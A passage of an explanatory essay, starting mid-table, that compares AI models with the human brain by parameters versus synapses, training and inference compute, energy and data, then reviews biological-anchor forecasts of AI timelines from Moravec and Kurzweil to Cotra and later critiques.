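| GPT-6 Astra | 10 trillion | Rumour, July 2026 | 10 | 100 |

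ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may be working at the same scale. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters.

### A system for 174 trillion parameters

The only claim to have matched the brain's synapse count concerns BaGuaLu, a training system that Chinese researchers built for the new Sunway supercomputer, about which China publishes little. Its developers reported in 2022 that it could train mixture-of-experts models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that it had "the capability to train" models with 174 trillion. That is slightly more than the 164 trillion synapses that Tang and colleagues estimated for the neocortex.

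SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, went further and reported that the supercomputer had run an AI model "as sophisticated as a human brain". The Chinese abstract of *高效训练百万亿参数预训练模型的系统挑战和对策*, a later article by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, describes a 174-trillion-parameter model that they had trained, but the English abstract describes one that they proposed.

To show that a system can train a model, engineers have to fit the model into the machine's memory, run some training steps and measure the speed. Doing this with 174 trillion parameters was a serious achievement, because training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the value itself and the running records used to adjust it, or 2.8 petabytes for the whole model. But such a test needs only a few steps, after which the parameters are still close to the random values they started with.

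A useful model would have taken far longer. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a year of computing comes to about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little less than Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Suppose that each token had used the same share of the parameters as in Kimi K3, which would be about 6.5 trillion of the 174 trillion:

3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (6 × 6.5 × 10¹² FLOP per token) ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ tokens

Llama trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so BaGuaLu would have needed some 19 years to process the same text. Using fewer experts per token would have made it faster, but each expert would have learned from less of the text.

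A model can reach a high parameter count without a supercomputer. In 2021, engineers at Alibaba trained a 10-trillion-parameter model in ten days on 512 GPUs. They saved time by first training a version whose layers all shared one set of parameters, then giving each layer its own copy and training further. If the GPUs were V100s running at 30% of their peak speed, training took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/50,000 of the estimate for Astra. The Alibaba model reached Astra's rumoured size five years before Astra but was far less capable.

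### How much a synapse can store

The ratios treat one parameter as equal to one synapse. One way to test this is to compare how much information each can hold.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated this for synapses in the hippocampus of a rat, a region important for memory. The spines that carry stronger synapses are larger, so size can stand in for strength. The researchers looked for places where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in size between them shows how imprecisely a synapse records its history. The paired spines were nearly the same size, typically within about 8%, although spines in general varied about 60-fold. That leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes:

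log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse

Several of the same researchers found in 2018 that synapses in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus had only six or seven distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits per synapse. Nobody knows the average across a human brain.

Developers usually store each parameter in 4 to 16 bits. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, notes that using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks Kimi K3.1 Pro from about 5.6 terabytes to 1.4. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's synapses would hold 59 to 590 terabytes, or 10 to 420 times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

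A model's file size overstates how much it has learned, though. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) reports that small models trained on random data, which they can only memorise, stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits barely raised this figure. A parameter and a synapse therefore seem to store similar amounts of information.

However, Morris and colleagues measured information that the model could reproduce, while the 4.7 bits are what an observer could read from the synapse's size under a microscope. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes this kind of upper limit from what a network could store and then retrieve through its own spikes, which may be much less.

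However, the same paper points out that a synapse can also store information by where it grows. If a neuron could form a new synapse with any of 10,000 others, the choice could carry up to log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, nearly three times as much as the synapse's strength. A full record of the brain's wiring would be larger. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) considers several ways to store one, the simplest of which identifies the two neurons and the two branch endings that meet at each synapse. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so identifying both takes 74 bits per synapse before recording any strengths. But much of that wiring presumably reflects growth and chance, so it would be wrong to count it all as memory.

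An AI model can't add or remove connections as freely as the brain can, because its designers decide in advance which numbers feed into which. But training can push a weight to nearly zero, which has much the same effect as removing the connection.

### Fixed values and changing synapses

A finished model's parameters stay fixed, so a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro made ten years from now will be identical to today's. The model can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its parameters.

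A synapse's strength depends partly on the number of receptors in the cell membrane, which fluctuates at random. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* analyses how these fluctuations blur the pattern of strengths and can eventually erase the information it encodes, unless the cell uses energy to counteract them. Some of a synapse's machinery is therefore used to preserve information, which takes almost no energy in a computer file.

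In both brains and models, ability can improve while the number of connections stays the same or falls. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as Kimi K3 but did clearly better on a ranking based on real users' tasks, after more training and some changes to its attention layers. Huttenlocher found that one- and two-year-olds had about 50% more synapses per cubic millimetre of frontal cortex than adults.

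### The share that runs the body

Comparing the whole brain with a program that mostly handles text may seem unfair, because much of the brain deals with balance, movement, breathing and the senses. Nobody has a good figure for how many synapses these functions use. Neuron counts are a misleading guide, because the cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but probably only a small share of its synapses. The cerebellum also seems to contribute to language and thought.

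If half of the brain's synapses did nothing except run the body, excluding them would lower the ratio of synapses to parameters for Kimi K3.1 Pro from 36–360 to 18–180. Even on the lowest estimate, bodily functions would have to take up 97% of the synapses for the rest to equal Kimi's parameter count.

### More facts from fewer connections

Large models store far more facts than any person, despite having fewer parameters than a person has synapses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review that the method used to train AI models might therefore be a better way of learning than the brain's. He said GPT-4 had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person.

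Models and brains have had very different experiences and use their capacity differently. Reading a 100,000-word book every week for 50 years comes to 260 million words, and Llama 3.1-405B trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains only about 10⁹ bits of learned information. Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, that is one bit per 100,000 synapses, so a shortage of synapses is very unlikely to limit how many facts a person knows.

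Hinton pointed out in 2014 that the brain has far more connections than a lifetime has seconds. A 30-year-old has at least 100,000 synapses for every second lived. Llama, by contrast, had 39 training tokens for each parameter. It makes sense for a brain to use many connections to learn as much as possible from each experience, and for a model to compress a huge amount of text into comparatively few parameters.

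This would explain why models store more facts than brains do, without assuming that a parameter does more than a synapse. Hinton could still be right, because models may well store facts more efficiently than brains would even if both had read the same text. But a child learns to talk from perhaps 100 million words or fewer, a tiny fraction of what leading models train on, so the brain seems to learn better when data is scarce.

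## Does an AI model use more computation than a human brain?

Training a leading model probably takes far more computation than a human brain performs in 30 years, but a conversation with the trained model probably takes far less than a brain performs in the same time. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training GPT-6 Astra took about 1,000 times the computation a brain performs in 30 years, while a fast conversation with Kimi K3 runs at about a fiftieth of the brain's rate. The brain's rate is so uncertain that either comparison could be wrong, but both hold for any rate between about 2 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

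### Training and a brain's lifetime

At the rate that Carlsmith thinks would probably be enough to match the brain, lifetime compute over 30 years is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ s ≈ 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Our World in Data's December 2026 estimate of Astra's training compute, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 1,000 times the computation a human brain does in 30 years. By the same measure, training GPT-3 in 2020 took a third of the brain's 30-year total, GPT-3.5 in 2022 nearly three times that total, and GPT-4 in 2023 about 22 times. At 40% utilisation, Astra's 100,000 chips could do 30 years of a brain's computation in under three hours.

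Other estimates of the brain's rate give very different ratios:

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Where the rate comes from | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Astra's training compute, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10²² | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central estimate | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of his mechanistic range | 10²⁶ | 10 |
| 10²¹ | Level he gives less than a 10% chance of being too low | 10³⁰ | 0.001 |

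The brain's rate of computation is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Estimates of it in the table vary by a factor of 100 million. The estimate for Astra would have a likely range of about a thousandfold from end to end, even if it deserved Epoch AI's worst confidence grade. Counting the brain's computation up to age 18 instead of 30 would raise every ratio by only two-thirds.

Including experiments and abandoned models would raise the ratios further. In a chart by Ostrovsky in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, final training runs account for less than a quarter of spending on research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that share applied to Astra, developing it would have taken more than 4,000 lifetimes of computation. The additional computation would cost a lot of money, but it would raise the ratio by less than a factor of ten.

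Astra's training would equal one human lifetime of brain computation if the brain ran at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That rate is ten times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, but it matches Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating every neuron and its spikes. If a computer would have to copy the brain in that much detail, Astra's training and a human lifetime involve roughly the same amount of computation.

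### One conversation and one brain

A finished model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI has guessed that GPT-5 has about 100 billion. At 100 tokens a second, which is far faster than anyone talks, Kimi K3 runs at:

2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 100 ≈ 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

To reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at this speed, a model would need 5 trillion active parameters, nearly twice as many as Kimi K3 has in total. Astra's number of active parameters is unknown. If it has the rumoured 10 trillion parameters and uses the same share of them per token as Kimi K3, one conversation would use about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the brain's rate.

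Training compares so differently because it does as much computation in a few months as running the model in a single conversation would do in thousands of years. Learning from a token takes three times as much computation as producing one. Llama 3.1-405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took as much computation as producing 47 trillion. At 100 tokens a second, a single conversation would take about 15,000 years to produce that many. Carlsmith gives an older example, the image classifier ResNet-152, which took about a billion times as much computation to train as it needs to classify one picture.

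Comparing rates can be misleading, because a model usually finishes a job sooner than a person would. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's response takes roughly 10¹⁴ calculations. A model with 100 billion active parameters can generate about 500 tokens, or nearly 400 words, with that much computation. Someone typing 40 words a minute would need about ten minutes to write the same amount. In that time, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 6,000 times the model's total. Even at 10¹² FLOP/s, near the bottom of the published estimates, the brain would perform six times the model's total.

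This advantage shrinks for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. With 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the same model would use about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is a thirtieth of what the brain would use in ten minutes if it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but over three times what it would use at 10¹³ FLOP/s.

A model can also briefly exceed the brain's rate while it processes a long document, because it can handle many input tokens at once. If Kimi K3 processed 100,000 tokens in ten seconds, it would run at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A person reading the same text at 250 words a minute would need about five hours, and their brain would use nearly 1,000 times as much computation in total as the model.

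### A data centre full of copies

About 50 fast conversations with Kimi K3 together use as much computation as one human brain, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a large data centre can run far more than 50 at once. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

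| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | One conversation with Kimi K3 | Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 brains | 59 million brains |
| 10¹⁵ | 1/50 of a brain | 590,000 brains |
| 10¹⁷ | 1/5,000 of a brain | 5,900 brains |
| 10²¹ | 1/50 million of a brain | 0.6 of a brain |

These figures measure amounts of arithmetic, so 590,000 brains' worth does not mean one mind 590,000 times as large as a person's. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as the site's users. In theory, the site could run 28 million conversations with Kimi K3 at once, each at 100 tokens a second. The practical number would be lower, since chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. The conversations would also share no information unless someone had built a system to connect them.

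### Energy

Scientists know the brain's energy use far better than its rate in FLOP/s, so energy is a firmer basis for comparison. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. An average American home uses that much in six months, according to Ostrovsky's figure for household use.

The best-documented estimate for a very large training run is for Grok 4. Epoch AI started from 246 million H100-hours at 700 watts per chip. It then multiplied by 2.03 for the rest of the computing hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and by 0.75 because the average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak:

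246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kWh

That is about 59,000 times the energy a brain uses in a lifetime. The chip-hours are uncertain because they are based largely on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would mean that the chips averaged about 56% of their theoretical 16-bit speed. This is slightly above the usual 30–50%, so one of the figures may be wrong, or xAI may have done some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Even a threefold error would leave the ratio at about 20,000 or more. Counting the whole body, which keeps the brain alive and uses about 100 watts, would lower the ratio to about 12,000.

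OpenAI has published no energy figure for Astra, but the site where it trained the model allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each building at 103 megawatts of computing equipment and about 50,000 chips. The 100,000 chips that OpenAI reported would therefore fill two buildings, or 206 megawatts, which is the power of 10 million brains. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50%. Taking the middle of both ranges, and the 109 days that the run would have lasted at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers:

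206 MW × 0.7 × 1.35 × 109 days × 24 hours ≈ 510,000 MWh

This is 510 gigawatt-hours, or nearly 100,000 brain lifetimes. Possible run lengths of 44 to 145 days give 200 to 680 gigawatt-hours. The site's power is also an estimate, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

The brain's energy efficiency relative to a computer's is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much computation the brain does. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took as much computation as a brain does in about 530 lifetimes, but as much energy as it uses in about 59,000. The brain would therefore get about 110 times as much computation out of each unit of energy. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it would get about 11,000 times as much, and at 10¹³ FLOP/s the two would be about equal.

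Chatbots compare much better with the brain on energy use when they are answering questions. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds. The brain of someone who spent ten minutes writing the reply would use 3.3 watt-hours, over five times as much. This comparison slightly overstates the chatbot's advantage, because the brain would have used the energy anyway, and agents that work on long tasks use much more than 0.6 watt-hours.

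### Words and sights

Astra trained on far more language than any person encounters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists its training text as more than 10 trillion tokens. That is the highest range the form offers, so the true amount could be several times larger.

Nobody counts the words a person hears, and the number must vary a great deal. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would hear about 330 million in 30 years, or roughly 430 million tokens. Astra's text is at least 23,000 times as much. Even if reading doubled the person's total, the ratio would still be over 10,000.

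If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs over 20 times as much computation per token of language as Astra did in training. The brain's lifetime compute comes to about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token heard. Astra's training compute comes to about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP per token if OpenAI used 10 trillion tokens, and less if it used more. However, the brain spends much of its computation on seeing, moving and everything else a person does.

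Counting only words also leaves out most of what people learn from. In Moravec's account of the retina, each of a million nerve fibres sends a signal about a patch of the image roughly ten times a second. If each signal carried one bit, two eyes would send the brain about 1,600 terabytes during the waking hours of 30 years. That is 40 times as much data as the minimum amount of text OpenAI reported, ten trillion tokens, which comes to 40 terabytes at about four characters per token. Most of the visual data is repetitive, though, since a room looks much the same from one tenth of a second to the next.

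Astra's training data also included over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. A million hours is nearly six times as long as a person is awake in 30 years (about 175,000 hours). But OpenAI represented the recordings partly as transcripts, captions and other text, which leave out most of what a person would have seen and heard.

### Did evolution do part of the training?

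Counting only the computation in a lifetime may understate what it took to train the brain. A model's parameters start out more or less random, but a newborn's brain already has its main regions, cell types and much of its wiring. Evolution produced that starting point over hundreds of millions of years, so 30 years of learning could be only the last stage of the brain's training.

Counting all earlier computation would reverse the result. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 10,000 lifetimes of 30 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a single line of ancestors would have performed about 10²⁸ FLOP over that time, ten times Astra's training compute. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's who used both lifetime and evolutionary totals in her forecasts, estimated the total for all animals at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

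The main reply is that evolution could pass on only a tiny amount of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four possibilities, so it holds two bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes

Recording the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each would take about 59 terabytes, about 75,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. Even Kimi K3, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would be about 1,800 times the size of the genome. A baby therefore can't inherit anything like a full set of trained synapses. It inherits rules for growing and adjusting a brain, and the details must come from experience or chance.

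This limits how much evolution could pass on, but even a small amount of information can take an enormous search to find. A thief might need a million attempts to find a safe's six-digit combination. The genome could likewise contain a learning method much better than any that AI researchers have found. It can also pass on working skills, such as a foal's ability to walk within hours of birth.

The closest thing to a genome in AI is a model's design, which includes its code, the layout of its layers and the training method. Researchers found that design through years of experiments, which are not counted in training compute. Comparing a final training run with a human lifetime therefore leaves out the search for a design on both sides. The comparison is a reasonable measure of how much computation each takes to learn once it has a design, but a poor guide to how much it would take to produce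 either one from nothing.

Including both searches would make the brain's total far larger. All of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, running for a year at 40% utilisation, would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 13 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's total for evolution. However, animals used most of that computation for everyday activities such as finding food and escaping predators. Natural selection depends only on which animals survive and breed, so engineers searching deliberately for a good design might need far less computation.

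Models also depend on computation in human brains, because people wrote much of the text they learn from. If people had written all 10 trillion tokens at one token a second, their brains would have performed about 10²⁸ FLOP while writing, again ten times Astra's own training compute. In fact, some of the text came from other models. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of Astra's synthetic data, and Astra's total doesn't include the compute used to train them. A lifetime total for a person's brain likewise leaves out the computation in the brains of the parents, teachers and writers that person learned from.

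## How well have forecasts based on brain computation held up?

Forecasters who started from the brain's computation were fairly good at predicting hardware and much worse at predicting when AI would match people. In the most detailed attempt, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of about 2050. Many people who study the question now think that is too late. Her biggest mistake, which had little to do with the brain, was expecting researchers to make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual gain has been about 200% a year.

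### From a brain figure to a date

Unlike intelligence, computation has an agreed unit, and its price has fallen for a century. A forecaster who knows how much computation a human-level machine needs can use the price trend to work out the year when someone can afford it. Forecasters estimated that amount from the brain because it was the only working example of human-level intelligence.

Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people cost so much less. He therefore estimated when the hardware would cost about $1,000, and extrapolated from the trend to the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had predicted that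 personal computers would match the brain in about 40 years.

Moravec was right about speed. A supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs roughly 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. But he also thought the machine would need 100 terabytes of memory, one byte for each synapse, and the card has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of that.

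Moravec also foresaw that large factory computers would do the training and that the results would be copied into many smaller machines. He guessed that the factory computer might be 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot. The cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra probably ran at about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a million times his figure for the brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same reasoning with a higher figure. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would match the brain and that $1,000 would buy them by about 2020. Hardware at that price is still 50 to 100 times too slow, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. He also expected human-level AI in 2029, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

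### Cotra's six anchors

Moravec had asked when people could afford to run a brain-like program, while Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train one. According to Epoch AI, her target was a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020) released the work for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that many of its numbers were still in flux.

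She began with the training compute that such a model would need using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took six guesses from biology, called them anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
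| Genome | A model with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. These medians come from Epoch AI's summary. For three of the anchors, they differ from the figures in Cotra's own text by up to a factor of ten.

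A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Cotra thought this figure was far too low as a training requirement, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The figure also implied that AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had already used almost enough compute to train an AI that could transform the world. She therefore assumed that training would take about 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, and further adjustments brought her median estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP.

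Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural-network anchors. These assume that the model would run at about ten times the brain's rate, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. Cotra also used the brain's rate to estimate the model's number of parameters, based on the ratio of computation to parameters typical of neural networks in 2020. The number of parameters then determined the estimate of how many examples the model must learn from, which had a median of about 22 trillion.

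The remaining input is the horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once. One that learns to run a company might have to wait a year. With a one-year horizon (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds):

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds × 2.2 × 10¹³ examples ≈ 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP

That is close to the long-horizon median in the table. Cotra said the horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds.

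The genome anchor combines the brain's rate of computation with far fewer parameters and a long horizon, as if training had to repeat evolution's search for a good genome. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over 600 million years is only about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

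### Turning FLOP into a year

Cotra then used three trends to estimate when a developer could pay for this much training. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed roughly every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

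Cotra estimated a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

### Does the brain's figure apply to a machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever a person can.) He argued that although a brain runs on about 20 watts, this doesn't imply that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The power and computation a machine needs depend on its design. A forecaster who doesn't know the design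 learns very little from how much power or computation the brain uses.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) by comparing other machines with their biological counterparts. Cars don't have leg muscles, and planes don't flap their wings. A telescope forms images much as an eye does, but the two differ by many orders of magnitude in almost every way that matters.

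Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late. He reasoned that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

Karnofsky (2021), who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied on its behalf in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would develop transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that her method is best used to set limits on the date. On this view, a design that needed less compute would only make the date earlier. Even if training had to use as much computation as evolution did, Cotra's model gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

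Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence in his essay. Researchers who don't know how to build a mind might waste far more computation than nature did, in which case the brain doesn't provide a limit either. Cotra's own adjustments show how large that waste could be, since her medium-horizon anchor is about 30 billion times the computation a brain performs in 32 years.

Another defence was that readers could replace any number they disagreed with. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. That was useful to him, but it also means the same brain-based method could produce dates 20 years apart.

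Today's models support part of Yudkowsky's objection. Kimi K3 performs about 10¹² FLOP to process three or four words, a ten-thousandth of what Cotra assumed for a subjective second. It can write long programs at that rate, which suggests a machine doesn't need the brain's rate for every kind of skilled work. But it can't do everything a person can, so a transformative model may need more than 10¹² FLOP per subjective second.

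### Which inputs were wrong

Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's measurements and its projections of what companies planned. Alexander used Crox's results to judge both forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, which also compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened.

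The comparison uses "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a developer doubles its chips and switches to an algorithm that needs half as much arithmetic, its effective compute quadruples.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 2.8-fold (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
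| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computation fairly closely, although many people in 2020 would have found such large data centres hard to believe. They left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Their error about algorithms accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total gap on a logarithmic scale. All these errors pushed the forecast in the same direction.

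A rough calculation shows how they combined. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute had grown 3.6-fold a year until 2025 and then 2.3- to 2.6-fold, as Cotra's later trends imply, it would have covered that distance between 2047 and 2050, close to her median. At 10.7-fold a year:

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11.7 years, or about 2032

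Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's more detailed model.

The brain's rate of computation matters less than these growth rates. If the brain's rate were ten times higher, the neural-network anchors would rise about 60-fold, because a larger model also needs more training data. That would delay the forecast date by less than two years at the growth rate Epoch AI measured, and by four or five years at Cotra's slower rate.

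#### Why she underestimated algorithms

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because she reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like this one, but couldn't measure progress towards a transformative model so easily.

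Even without her adjustment, the study implies gains of only about 70% a year. Later research found that algorithmic progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, whereas building a frontier model is by definition at the limit of what anyone can do.

Some critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model rested on one or two rough guesses, such as the algorithm forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research correctly predicted faster progress, and thought Cotra's range of dates was too narrow because she had used single values for uncertain inputs.

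Some of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure had pushed Cotra towards a respectable-sounding date, and that she would have adjusted another input if this one had pointed to 2030. Alexander doubts it, because she had almost no other research on algorithms to choose from. The suspicion is hard to test.

#### The compute trend and the horizon

Forecasts of physical compute alone were also too low. In March 2022, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10²⁶. It later estimated that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. It had also expected the largest run to pass Cotra's lowest anchor, 10²⁸ FLOP, around August 2030. If training compute grows four- or fivefold a year from Astra's level, a developer will pass that anchor in the first half of 2028.

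Alexander also tried to check Cotra's horizons against tests by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. By February 2026, that length was several hours for the best models and approaching a day. He concluded that a horizon of seconds was too short and one of years probably too long, and that keeping only the middle-horizon anchor would barely change the result.

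This part of his argument is weaker, because METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must run during training before it gets feedback. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next token, with feedback on every prediction, yet they can now do tasks that take hours. This could equally well mean that short horizons were closer to the truth, in which case Cotra's requirement was too high as well as her growth rates too low. Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes this less clear, since the reward comes later.

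Alexander considers the method largely vindicated, because correcting two inputs produces a date of 2030, which agrees with other current forecasts. But 2030 is still in the future, and the agreement doesn't show that the date is right, especially since some of those forecasters learned from Cotra's work. Alexander also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. He attributes this to the methods of 2020 improving faster than Cotra expected, rather than to a wholly new approach.

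### A thousand lifetimes

GPT-3.5's training compute passed the central estimate of a brain's lifetime compute in 2022, and training Astra has since used about 1,000 times that estimate. In November 2026, forecasters still thought AI that could replace the best human researchers had yet to arrive. A lifetime's worth of compute is therefore not enough by itself to produce a machine that matches people at most work.

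With current training methods, AI systems may learn less from each operation than the brain does. Or the brain may compute faster than the central estimate, owe more of its ability to evolution, or learn from richer experience than text provides. The training totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

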